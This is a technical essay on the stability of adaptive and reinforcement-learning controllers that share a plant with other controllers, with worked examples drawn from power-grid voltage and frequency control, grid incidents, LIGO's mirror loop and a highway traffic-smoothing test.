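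An earlier study, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008), gave the control system a larger role. The researchers simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the simulated aircraft drifted, dived and spun much as the real one had. With a modern adaptive controller it completed the manoeuvre, and they concluded that such a controller would have flown all 200 X-15 flights safely. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because they had no flight recordings from the accident, had assumed the 80% figure, and didn't reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin.

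### Repairs and their costs

After Rohrs' example, researchers added several safeguards to adaptive laws. The table compares their effects with zero reference and a constant disturbance, assuming slow drift. The first three safeguards are tuned to stop the gain at 8.5 when the disturbance is 3, which leaves a gain margin of 6 dB.

| Repair | Disturbance of 3 | Disturbance of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | unstable after 800 s | unstable after 200 s |
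| Dead zone: no adaptation while the error is below 0.167 | gain stops at 8.5 | unstable |
| Leakage: subtract 0.00327k from dk/dt | gain settles at 8.5 | gain settles at 13.7 |
| Projection: never let k exceed 8.5 | gain stops at 8.5 | gain stops at 8.5 |
| Normalization: divide dk/dt by 1 + y² | unstable after 814 s | unstable after 216 s |
| Adaptation 100 times slower | unstable after 22 hours | unstable after 5.5 hours |

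How well a dead zone works depends on how accurate the assumed limit on the disturbance is. The dead zone also leaves errors below the threshold uncorrected, even when they come from a badly tuned gain.

Leakage, also known as sigma-modification, needs no such limit, but the controller gradually loses the gain it has learned. Once the disturbance ends, the gain in this example decays towards zero with a time constant of about five minutes. This is harmless here because the plant is stable without control, but it is harmful on an unstable plant such as dx/dt = x + u, which needs a gain above 1. Suppose the gain follows dk/dt = x² − 0.01k and starts at 3. While the error is small, the gain decays, falling below 1 after about 110 seconds. The error then grows until it is large enough to push the gain back up. After one or more such bursts, the loop settles at a gain of exactly 1 with a permanent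 error of 0.1. If a safe gain is known, leakage towards that gain instead of zero avoids this problem.

Projection gives the firmest limit but requires the most prior knowledge. The gain can drift to the edge of the permitted range and stay there, so the loop must have enough margin at every point on that edge. A cap based on the fixed-gain limit doesn't by itself rule out the fast instability at 16.1 radians per second, which began inside that limit. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection to make the control of linear plants robust to unmodelled dynamics when the controller can measure every state.

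Normalization does almost nothing about slow drift, but it works well against large upsets. In the tank without delay, it reduces the final gain after a 10 cm error from 10.2 to 2.9. However, it also slows adaptation when the error is largest. Reducing the adaptation rate everywhere only postpones drift, and it delays the response to real changes in the plant. But the lower rate makes a measured margin more useful, because the gains hardly change while the loop responds.

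Low-pass filtering did not solve the problem. Rohrs and colleagues report that a filter on the plant's output leaves it unchanged, and that a filter on the error only lowers the dangerous frequency. A 2021 timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society lists guaranteed margins among the field's latest milestones, long after the first stability proofs.

### The L1 dispute

L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao introduced in the mid-2000s, combines very fast adaptation with a low-pass filter. An estimator infers the disturbance acting on the plant, and the controller cancels only the part of the estimate that passes the filter. Supporters argue that this separates the speed of learning from robustness, because the filter limits how fast the control signal can change, so an engineer can speed up the estimator without reducing the delay margin to zero. They also point to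 bounds on the transient response and to successful flight tests.

Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and other adaptive control researchers disputed this in 2014. They argued that as the estimator gets faster, the controller approaches a fixed linear one, so the adaptation contributes little. They also objected that very fast estimators cause numerical problems, and that the filter prevents exact tracking of changing references.

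The tank shows what both sides mean. Suppose the desired behaviour is dx/dt = −2x and the filter is b/(s + b). With an infinitely fast estimator, the estimated disturbance is dx/dt − u. Substituting this into the control law gives

u = −(2 + b)x − 2b∫x dt

In this limiting case, the controller is an ordinary proportional-integral controller, and the critics are right about it. Supporters can reply that it has a definite delay margin, which is 0.44 seconds for b = 1 and 0.12 seconds for b = 10. Both are below the 0.785 seconds of the plain controller with a gain of 2, so the filter sets a trade-off but doesn't remove it. A second copy on the same tank cuts the margin for b = 10 to 0.06 seconds, because each copy treats the other's flow as a disturbance to cancel. The disagreement remains for slower estimators and for plants whose parameters vary strongly, where the controller is no longer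 equivalent to a fixed linear one.

### Policies that learn beside other learners

A policy that learns online from reward can drift for the same reason, although it doesn't use Rohrs' formulas. The delayed tank's cost was almost the same at gains of 2.5 and 5, but only the lower gain met the usual margins. If noise in the measured reward is larger than this difference in cost, continued learning can move the gain anywhere between the two values without a detectable change in reward.

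Exploration noise can provide excitation, but it increases wear and worsens control. On a shared plant, the other automated systems also react to the noise. They are unmodelled dynamics that can change at any time, unlike the neglected factor in Rohrs' plant, which was fixed.

Gain drifts upward faster when two controllers learn at once. Suppose a constant outflow acts on the delayed tank and each controller raises its gain at the rate x². Both respond to the same remaining error, so their total gain reaches the plant's limit of 7.85 in half the time one learner would need from the same starting total. If they started with equal gains, each is then at 3.93. A supplier's cap of 7 on its own controller would not have prevented this, even though 7 is below the limit for a single controller, because the caps, like fixed gains, must add up to less than the plant's limit.

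*Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) describes two learners in one control loop. One chooses a pitch rate for a simulated aerial vehicle, the other moves a control surface to achieve it, and both learn during the flight. Their gains grew over about the first ten seconds. Between 15 and 17 seconds, the control surface oscillated rapidly because the second learner was following an oscillating command from the first.

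Li and van Kampen added a penalty with a hand-picked weight to the training objective to favour a falling Lyapunov function. This made the tracking error somewhat smaller and smoother, but the function still rose early in the flight, and the scheme has no mechanism to reject an update that would make the loop unstable. The vehicle also followed a sine wave throughout, which kept the loop excited in a way that steady flight would not.

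### Updates that must pass a gain test

A stricter approach is to use the learning algorithm to generate a new controller, but install it only if it meets a stability condition. Checking the new controller alone isn't enough, because switching between two controllers can destabilise a loop that either would stabilise on its own.

Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, give such a condition for the arrangement described earlier, in which a neural network responds to inferred disturbances on a plant that a conventional controller already stabilises. Each new network starts with an empty memory and receives the current state as if it were a sudden disturbance. Switching far from the set point therefore gives the loop a large kick, which a high-gain network amplifies. The update may go ahead only if

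p(m + 1)|x| ≤ r

where p is a bound on the gain of the plant with its conventional controller, m is the gain of the new network, |x| is the size of the current state and r is a budget for this update. For example, with p = 2 and r = 1, a state of size 0.1 permits a network gain of up to 4. A state of 0.4 permits only 0.25, and at 0.5 or more the old network has to stay. All networks must also respect one overall cap on their gain.

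The squares of the budgets must add up to a finite total so that the effects of endless updates can't accumulate. This version of the guarantee covers disturbances that die out. If a disturbance persists and the budgets keep shrinking, the state may never again be small enough for an update to pass. For lasting disturbances of limited size, Saccani and colleagues give a second version that guarantees the state stays bounded, with budgets that need not shrink to zero.

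The optimiser can stop early without affecting stability, because the guarantee depends on the gain, not on how good the new network is. An engineer can attempt updates on a fixed schedule or wait until the state is small enough for a chosen gain.

Saccani and colleagues tested the scheduled version in two simulations. In the first, two vehicles had to pass through a narrow gap, and the scheme attempted an update every 0.1 seconds. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35% lower than with a network trained in advance and then frozen, and 40% lower when sudden pushes hit the vehicles. In the second, a vehicle followed a circle between two moving obstacles and attempted an update every 0.05 seconds. The cost was lower than with either the frozen network or a planner that recalculated its actions at every step.

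Neither simulation included an error in the plant model, and Saccani and colleagues leave robustness to such errors for future work. On a shared plant this is the main gap. As with fixed networks, a counterpart missing from the model looks like a disturbance. If the tank's conventional controller and an omitted prompt counterpart each apply −2x, and the network opposes the counterpart's flow with a gain of m, the level follows

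dx/dt = −4x + 2mx

and the tank is unstable when m exceeds 2. The admission test would still accept a gain of 3, provided that this was below the overall cap and the level was close enough to the set point.

The overall cap must therefore allow for every counterpart that the model may omit or misrepresent, which in this example puts it below 2. The bound p needs the same care because it changes when a helpful counterpart trips or is retuned. An operator who learns of such a change should suspend updates until both numbers are recalculated and keep a tested frozen controller ready to take over.

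## A worked case: frequency and voltage control in grids with many inverters

An inverter connects a solar farm, wind turbine or battery to the alternating-current grid, and fast software decides how much power it delivers. Conventional power stations use synchronous generators, heavy machines that turn in step with the grid. Inertia, voltage control and damping used to come from the physics of these machines but increasingly depend on control systems, according to a report on grid protection by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Many companies write this control software, and their inverters all react to the same frequency and to voltages that affect one another.

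Grid frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and the inertia of the spinning machines slows the fall. Engineers measure this inertia by H, the energy stored in the machines divided by their rated power. If a 50 Hz grid with H = 5 seconds loses 5% of its generation, the frequency starts to fall at 0.25 Hz per second, or at 0.5 Hz per second with half the inertia.

Low inertia also reduces the stability margin. Grids usually correct frequency errors with droop control, in which each source changes its power in proportion to the error. Suppose every source has a 5% droop, so a 5% frequency error changes its output by its full rating. If the whole grid acts as one rotating mass with H = 5 and no other damping, its frequency error follows the same equation as the tank with a gain of 2, and the delay margin is 0.785 seconds. Halving the inertia doubles the gain to 4 and cuts the delay margin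 to 0.393 seconds, the same effect as adding a second controller to the tank.

### A learned policy for frequency

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, replace the straight line of droop control with a learned curve. Each policy measures only the frequency deviation ωᵢ at its own bus, a point where equipment connects to the network. The model for each bus is

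Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here M is inertia, p is the net power supplied, D is natural damping and u is the power that the policy removes. The last term is the power that flows to neighbouring buses, which depends on differences in phase angle θ.

The stability condition is that each uᵢ rises with ωᵢ and equals zero when there is no deviation. To prove it, Cui and colleagues use a Lyapunov function that adds the kinetic energy of the machines' deviations to the energy stored in the angle differences. Apart from a small extra term that they need to prove exponential convergence, this function changes at the rate

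−Σ Dᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² − Σ (ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*))

where ω* is the common deviation at which the grid settles. If every policy is increasing, the two factors in the second sum always have the same sign, so the policies can only remove energy. This is a form of passivity argument, and it works for any number of inverters without knowledge of the line parameters.

Each policy is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Its units switch on one after another as the deviation grows, and each changes the slope of the curve. Training can adjust the slopes and switching points but can't make the total slope negative.

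Cui and colleagues tested the policies on a simulated New England network with 39 buses and ten generators. They trained the policies with the simple equation above, but tested them with a more detailed generator model and included the inverters' frequency measurement. The average loss, which combines the largest frequency deviation with control effort, was about 11% lower than with the best linear droop. After a sudden load increase, the largest deviation was similar to that under droop, so the lower loss came from reduced control effort.

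A neural policy without the monotone condition also reached a steady, finite loss in training, but it made the simulated grid unstable. The training runs lasted only two simulated seconds, which gave an instability little time to affect the loss.

The guarantee covers only part of the stated region. That region includes every state in which connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees in phase, whatever their frequencies. If two neighbouring generators differ by 1 Hz, the angle between them changes by 90 degrees in a quarter of a second, so the grid can leave the region. The proof therefore holds only on a level set of the Lyapunov function that lies inside the region.

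### A learned policy for voltage

Voltage is a more local problem. On a distribution feeder, the network that carries power from a substation to customers, inverters can raise or lower the voltage by changing their reactive power. This is power that flows back and forth within each cycle without delivering net energy. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, use the model

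v = Xq + v_env, with dqᵢ/dt = uᵢ(vᵢ)

where v lists the voltages, q lists the reactive powers, and v_env is the part of the voltage set by loads and solar output. The entry Xᵢⱼ gives the effect of reactive power at bus j on the voltage at bus i. It depends on the reactance of the lines that the two buses share on their paths to the substation.

The policy at each bus does nothing while the voltage is within 5% of its nominal value. Outside that range, its output must fall strictly as the voltage rises, and it must grow without limit as the error grows. The Lyapunov function is V = ½uᵀXu. Since the voltages change at the rate Xu, V measures how fast they are moving, and

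dV/dt = Σ (slope of policy i) × (dvᵢ/dt)²

The slopes are negative outside the permitted range, so V keeps falling until every voltage is back inside it.

Shi and colleagues simulated a 56-bus Southern California Edison feeder with five controllers. Over 500 disturbances, the monotone policies restored the voltage in an average of 32 steps, compared with 48 for a linear rule, and used a third less reactive power. The same learning algorithm without the monotonicity constraint left voltages outside the permitted range in 30–40% of scenarios.

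The linear rule in that comparison has a fixed slope, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) makes a fairer comparison by also training the linear rule's slope. The table gives the average number of steps to recovery and the share of scenarios in which the unconstrained policy failed.

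| Simulated feeder | Tuned linear rule | Monotone policy | Unconstrained policy's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 57% |

The monotone policy recovered in every scenario. The constraint may slow recovery, because on the three-phase feeders the unconstrained policy took only 5 or 6 steps when it succeeded. But the scenarios where it succeeded may have been easier.

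### How the slope limit falls as inverters join

In the continuous-time proof, any negative slope is stable, however steep. When an inverter acts in steps, the steepness has an upper limit. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) defines a policy's output as the amount by which it reduces reactive power at each step, so a stabilising slope is positive in that paper. It shows that a feeder is stable near its set point if every policy's slope is positive and below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of X.

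Suppose one unit of reactive power raises the voltage at the end of a feeder by 0.1 units, both measured relative to their rated values. An inverter there with a slope of k multiplies the voltage error by 1 − 0.1k at each step, so k must be below 20 for the error to shrink. With n identical inverters at the same point, the factor is 1 − 0.1nk and the limit on k falls to 20/n.

A supplier might choose a slope of 10, which removes the whole error in one step when the inverter is alone. A second identical inverter makes the factor −1, and the voltage oscillates without dying down. With a third, the factor is −2, and the error doubles in size at every step.

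If measurements arrive one step late, the limit is half as high. Requiring a 6 dB gain margin halves it again.

| Inverters at the same point | Slope limit, current measurement | Slope limit, one step late | One step late, with 6 dB margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The slope limit also depends on where the inverters are. With up-to-date measurements, four inverters at the far end of the feeder can each have a slope of up to 5. If they are evenly spaced along the feeder, the limit is 9.6, because an inverter near the substation has less effect on the voltage.

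Cui and colleagues also let the limit differ from bus to bus and choose the limits that leave the most room for training. On a simulated 33-bus feeder, the average cost was 0.44 for the linear rule, 0.38 for neural policies with one common limit and 0.36 for those with individual limits. Choosing individual limits requires knowing X, which the grid operator can estimate from smart-meter data. When someone connects another inverter, the operator has to recalculate the limits and may have to lower them for inverters already in service.

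Feng and colleagues derive a similar limit and report that their policies for the 13-bus feeder satisfy it when the policies act more than 0.82 times per second. Their simulations used one action per second, so the proof guarantees a gain margin of only 1/0.82 = 1.22, or 1.7 dB. They note that real inverters sample thousands of times per second, which makes this limit easy to meet. But fast sampling doesn't remove other delays. For the steepest slopes consistent with the 0.82 figure, linear analysis gives a delay margin of 0.96 seconds, and each new inverter can reduce that margin.

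### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Later papers relax some of these restrictions. In the earlier designs, each policy responds only to the voltage at its own bus and has to be monotone by itself. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) lets policies also use measurements from other buses, and requires only that the policies be monotone jointly. It builds them from input-convex neural networks, relying on the fact that the slope of a convex function never decreases. The condition holds by design for any pattern of communication, so nobody has to redesign the method for each one.

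*NEO-Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2025) replaces the linear voltage model with ReLU networks trained to represent the nonlinear relationship between power and voltage. It then directly computes the equilibrium between the voltages and the inverters' responses. On a 33-bus test feeder, this method regulated voltage better than linear and rule-based methods. However, the control loop doesn't necessarily converge to an equilibrium even if one exists, so stability still needs a separate check.

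*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) uses imitation learning with stability constraints to train neural frequency controllers for microgrids. In imitation learning, a policy learns by copying another controller.

### Checking the assumptions against a real grid

The frequency proof assumes constant voltages and lines without resistance, while the voltage proof treats active power, the part that delivers energy, as an outside disturbance. On a feeder whose resistance is as large as its reactance, active power affects voltage as much as reactive power does, so a battery that changes its output to correct the frequency also disturbs the voltage. If the battery also cuts its output when the voltage is high, the disturbance feeds back into the frequency loop. An inverter could therefore meet the conditions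 of both proofs without any proof that the two loops are stable together.

The linear voltage model also ignores line losses. This omission seems to matter less, because Feng and colleagues simulated the full nonlinear equations and the voltage recovered under their policies in every test.

Both proofs assume that an inverter's power responds immediately to a command. In real inverters, measurement filters and inner control loops delay the response, and the monotone conditions don't limit how steep a policy can be. In the grid with H = 5, suppose every source follows a frequency policy ten times as steep as a 5% droop. The policies meet the condition, but the delay margin is 0.079 seconds. If the inertia halves, the margin falls to 0.039 seconds. An engineer should therefore add an upper limit on the slope, based on the longest delay and the lowest inertia expected in service.

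Real inverters also have limited capacity. Cui and colleagues include power limits in their frequency policies, but the voltage theorem requires a response that grows without limit. Once an inverter reaches its maximum reactive power, it can't correct any further error, and the voltage may stay outside the permitted range.

The assumption about the other controllers is the hardest to check, because each of them has to satisfy a compatible condition. Conventional droop control meets the monotone condition in the simple frequency model but can fail a stricter test in a more detailed model. *Network-Independent Incremental Passivity Conditions for Grid-Forming Inverter Control* (Miller, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports that droop control is not passive at low frequencies. It also proves that hybrid-angle control can be passive, so inverters that use it can connect to passive lines in any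 arrangement and keep the stability guarantee. But connecting such an inverter doesn't make installed inverters that use other methods passive.

Equipment may also behave differently from its model. A CSIRO report on distribution networks cites earlier experiments that found significant inconsistencies in how inverters respond to disturbances, particularly in weak grids. Feng and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only buses with a controller, so the voltage elsewhere on the feeder could still be out of range.

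To find some of these problems before installation, an engineer can use a simulator with reactive inverters and run frequency and voltage control together.

### Oscillations in Australia's West Murray Zone

Conventional controllers already interact in ways their designers didn't intend. According to ECD Online's *Increasing grid resiliency in Australia*, oscillations in the West Murray Zone in 2019–20 led the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) to reduce the output of five solar farms. The inverters used conventional controls.

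The farms had to run at half their combined capacity of 350 megawatts for seven months. PV Tech's *Constraints on Australian solar farms lifted following ‘mammoth’ industry effort* (2020) reports that the restrictions ended after the farms received new inverter settings. PV Tech attributes the restrictions to grid congestion, but the remedy fits the oscillation explanation better, since retuning an inverter wouldn't normally relieve an overloaded line.

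AEMO continued to record oscillations after the restrictions ended. AEMO's *Sub-Synchronous Oscillations in the West Murray Area* (2021) describes intermittent voltage oscillations at 16–19 Hz. They usually measured about 0.5% of the voltage from peak to peak, occasionally about 1%, and lasted from tens of seconds to several minutes. One episode in August 2020 began seven seconds after a transmission line tripped, while others began without a preceding network disturbance.

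At 17 Hz, a delay of 10 milliseconds adds 61 degrees of phase lag. The models behind the two learned designs leave out most of the inverter dynamics at such frequencies, so their proofs couldn't rule out this kind of oscillation.

According to ECD Online, these oscillations are most often a symptom of low system strength. In a weak grid, a given change in an inverter's output moves the voltage more, which corresponds to a larger x in the feeder example. Doubling x halves the slope limit, so a setting that is safe in a strong grid can be unstable in a weak one.

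Finding the source of the oscillations took years. AEMO's *Power System Oscillations* records that two network companies, AusNet and Powercor, installed extra monitoring equipment to help the investigation. AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations March 2023 Update* reports some correlation between the start of oscillations and changes in sunlight. This correlation would fit a stability margin that varies with the solar farms' output, but it doesn't establish the cause.

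AEMO's more detailed technical note from July 2025, *Analysis of Sub-Synchronous Oscillation in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia*, uses impedance analysis, which examines how voltage and current respond to each other at each frequency. It compares the results with detailed simulations and field measurements. The same approach could show how much margin a learned policy has near an operating point.

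### The Iberian blackout

A blackout hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes it as Europe's largest since 2003, with 55 million people affected and more than 30 gigawatts lost.

In its final report, a 49-member expert panel found no single cause (ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, 2026). It identified a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in voltage regulation practices, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections and uneven stabilisation capabilities. These findings concern conventional equipment and operating practices, not learned controllers.

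PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, identified voltage control as the problem, not renewable energy.

Bialek considers the direct cause to be an overlooked interaction between power system oscillations and voltage stability. The frequency and voltage designs for learned controllers each treat the other quantity as fixed or as an outside disturbance, so a policy could pass separate tests for damping and voltage and still fail when the actions that reduce an oscillation also push the voltage out of range.

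### Data centres as a new kind of counterpart

Large loads can also act as counterparts. On 4 May 2026, the North American standards body NERC issued an alert on data centres and other computational loads. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out actions for grid companies. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports large load reductions initiated by customers, and significant oscillations. Both occurred within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

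NERC (2026) reports that existing planning studies had not predicted the load losses. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), the seven actions are not mandatory standards. However, grid companies had to answer 33 questions about them by 3 August.

Feedback can amplify the disturbance from a load that swings independently of the grid's frequency. In the grid with a 5% droop and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a data centre whose demand swings once per second makes the frequency swing too. Droop control makes these frequency swings 1.4 times as large as they would be without it when H is 5, and 2.3 times as large when H is 2.5. Both loops are stable, so a test that checks only for stability would miss the amplification.

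A load that disconnects or reduces its demand when the voltage changes is part of the feedback loop. The voltage model of Shi and colleagues puts all loads into v_env, which the policies can't affect. If a policy's action could cause a data centre to disconnect, that model is wrong, and the simulator needs to include the load's response.

### Evidence from simulations, recordings and hardware

The published results for these learned grid policies come from simulations, not a live grid. Shi et al. and Feng et al. also ran their policies with recorded load and solar data. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* used operating data from the campus microgrid at the University of California, San Diego. Recorded data doesn't change in response to the policy's actions.

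In work for CSIRO, two Australian universities connected conventional inverters and energy storage systems on a test bench and studied how they interact during grid disturbances. A possible next step is to run a learned policy on a similar bench beside several makes of inverter, with their actual filters, delays and protection settings. Engineers could then vary the grid's strength and the policy's gain until an oscillation starts, without putting customers at risk.

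## Commissioning on a running plant, and what deployments have shown

Outside the power grid, a few learned controllers have taken over real control loops alongside other automated systems. The best documented case is at LIGO Livingston, a gravitational-wave observatory in Louisiana.

### A mirror loop at LIGO Livingston

LIGO measures tiny changes in the length of two 4-kilometre arms by bouncing laser light between hanging mirrors. Thousands of control systems keep its parts aligned, as Tracey and Buchli explain in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth* (2025). The hardest loop controls a tilting motion that the arm mirrors share. Pressure from the laser light makes this motion unstable at about 2.3 Hz, so the loop has to stay closed while the observatory is running.

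*Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes using a neural policy to control this loop. After more than a decade of improvements, the conventional controller had a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of only 15–20 degrees. It also passed sensor noise on to the mirrors at 10–30 Hz, where the noise hides signals from heavy black holes. A steeper filter would block more noise, but its phase lag would use up the remaining margin.

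The team first measured the plant by adding random noise to the actuator commands while the old controller was running. The noise had to stay small because too much can knock the laser out of resonance, and recovery takes 30–90 minutes. They then built a linear simulator from these measurements and trained the policy in it.

The reward came from filters that split the signals into frequency bands. One filter measured the tilt error below about 3 Hz, and three others measured the policy's commands at 8–20 Hz, 20–30 Hz and above 30 Hz. None measured a stability margin. The algorithm turned each result into a score between 0 and 1 and multiplied the scores, so a policy that failed in any band received a reward near zero.

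For each training run, the simulator drew a new noise level and moved the unstable pole by up to 20%. Each run lasted 1,024 simulated seconds, long enough for a slowly growing oscillation to affect the reward. The listed settings don't include changes in loop gain or delay.

The team tried the method on a small optical cavity at Caltech's 40-metre prototype before using it at Livingston. There, a frozen policy running 256 times per second had sole control of the loop for well over an hour in total across April, August and December 2024. The table gives root-mean-square values in counts, the digital units of LIGO's control system.

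| Test | Commands at 10–30 Hz, old controller | Commands at 10–30 Hz, policy | Tilt error, old controller | Tilt error, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, 55 minutes | 0.68 | 0.16 | 11.3 | 33.5 |
| December, 12.5 minutes | 0.79 | 0.025 | 11.3 | 33 |

In December, the policy cut the harmful commands by a factor of 32 by giving up precision that the observatory didn't need. By the team's calibration, the tilt error rose from about 30 to 80 nanoradians, still well below the limit of 250.

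### Evidence on the policy's margins

Buchli and colleagues state that they have no theoretical predictor of robustness for this method. Before deployment, they tested candidates in simulation with up to ten times the normal seismic noise, shifted poles, sudden disturbances and delays of up to 50 control steps, or 195 milliseconds. They don't report a delay margin or how the policy performed at each delay. The old loop's gain crosses one between 1 and 3 Hz, so its phase margin corresponds to a delay margin of very roughly 14–56 milliseconds. Tolerating a delay of 195 milliseconds would have been a large improvement, but the test range alone doesn't show that the policy did so.

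Caltech Experimental Gravity's web page *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO* gives margins above 6 dB and 30 degrees for the learned controller. Those figures are for a linear controller on the loop that measures arm length. The published policy that was deployed is a neural network on the tilt loop, so the figures don't establish its margins.

Such a measurement would also need care because the policy's response was clearly nonlinear above about 2.5 Hz, so the margin could depend on the size of the test signal. Above about 5 Hz, the policy's commands were also less stationary than the old controller's, meaning their strength varied more over time. Buchli and colleagues consider this harmless at present but want to reduce it, because it could cause false alarms in a more sensitive detector.

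They also designed linear controllers with a disk margin of at least 0.5, which guarantees 4.4 dB of gain margin and 28 degrees of phase margin. In simulation, the December policy outperformed the linear controllers with a similar input history. It also responded much more gently to a sudden disturbance near the unstable frequency, partly because its network limits the size of every command. The policy didn't have to meet the same disk margin, so the comparison doesn't show whether it does.

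An hour of operation is also limited evidence. Even if no run lost control of the mirrors, one hour would rule out only failure rates above about three per hour with 95% confidence, assuming failures occur at random at a constant rate.

The other loops stayed conventional. The simulator modeled their influence as part of the random noise on the mirrors, so in training they could disturb the policy but not respond to it. It also left out the slow controllers that do part of the work below about 0.1 Hz, where the simulation matched the observatory less well. The real loops did respond to the policy, and it kept the mirrors stable. Tracey and Buchli describe using the method on all the mirror loops as a future possibility. That would require new tests, because each policy would then run alongside other learned policies.

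### A hundred cars on a Nashville highway

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in traffic where the surrounding drivers react to the test cars. In November 2022, 100 cars joined rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to damp stop-and-go waves, which grow because a line of human drivers is not string stable. In 97 of the cars, a learned policy chose the speed and gap settings for the car's own adaptive cruise control, and a small computer entered them by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons.

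Every policy therefore interacted with the cruise control in its own car. The cruise-control model came from experiments with a Nissan Leaf, although the 97 cars were Nissan Rogues, and the team assumed that the model was close enough. In the training simulator, the lead car replayed a recording of a human-driven car. The car with the learned controller followed, along with simulated human drivers who reacted to it. The original simulator had only one lane, and *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes adding a model of lane changes.

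A central program also sent target speeds to the cars. It combined reports that the cars sent every second with commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old. For waves six minutes apart, a three-minute delay is half a cycle, so using the old data directly could have slowed the cars at the wrong time. The program therefore predicted the current traffic before setting the target speeds.

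The team compared two versions of this program and twelve vehicle controllers in simulation before choosing a combination. They scored fuel economy, traffic flow and average speed, but not stability margins.

The cars didn't remove the waves, and the team hadn't expected them to. The best evidence that they damped the waves is anecdotal. On 16 November, two cars with active controllers weakened a wave, which grew again as four cars with inactive controllers drove through it. Several active cars then weakened it again.

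Comparing whole days is harder. The fuel map showed large areas of high consumption on 16 November, when the controllers were active 38% of the time, and none as large on 17 November, when they were active 78% of the time. But the traffic may have differed, and communication with the cars was more reliable on the second day. The main area of high consumption on the first day coincided with a group of inactive controllers, but it also included an uphill stretch, and drivers may have switched the controllers off because the traffic was already bad.

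*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a Berkeley blog post, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. There was no randomised comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the savings the policies caused. One of the 100 cars used a conventional model-based controller, and *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) presents evidence that this car dissipated a wave on its own.

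The same paper put the expected share of automated cars at 1–3% of the traffic, with 30–100 human-driven cars around each. The learned controllers had few chances to interact closely, so the test can't show whether a highway full of cars using them would be stable.

### Later tests on real machines

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares learned and rule-based controllers that decide when to run heat and power equipment. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller had lower costs and kept the supply closer to its target. Over three days on the real plant, it did worse on both measures, even though the simulator had been calibrated to the plant. Its costs were slightly higher (8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour compared with 8.3), and its average deviation from the target was 3.5 degrees compared with 1.1. Three days are too few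 to settle the cost difference, but the difference in supply quality is large.

In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), a learned speed controller followed a speed command with a 12.6-second cycle about 1.3 seconds late, compared with 3.8 seconds for a conventional controller. This cut the phase lag at that frequency from 109 to 37 degrees. The loader's path-following controller stayed the same. If that controller adjusts its speed commands to the loader's movement, the faster inner loop leaves it more phase margin.

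Two papers concern the EXL-50U tokamak, which confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) tests one frozen policy on models of four plasma pulses, then reports using it to control the real device. In *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026), a simulated plasma stayed within safe limits with measurement noise and 2 milliseconds of delay, but its vertical position oscillated moderately. The test added noise and delay together, so it can't show how much of the oscillation came from lost phase margin. Raising the delay alone would have separated the effects of noise and delay.

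### An order for commissioning

These tests used only some of the steps that would protect a shared plant. The table lists the steps from least to most risky, along with what the LIGO and highway teams reported.

| Step | LIGO Livingston | Highway test |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | none reported | none reported |
| Limited authority | command size limited, but sole control of the loop | speed settings limited, with the car's cruise control still in charge |
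| Injected test signals | used with the old controller to model the plant | speed changes on another car model, to model its cruise control |
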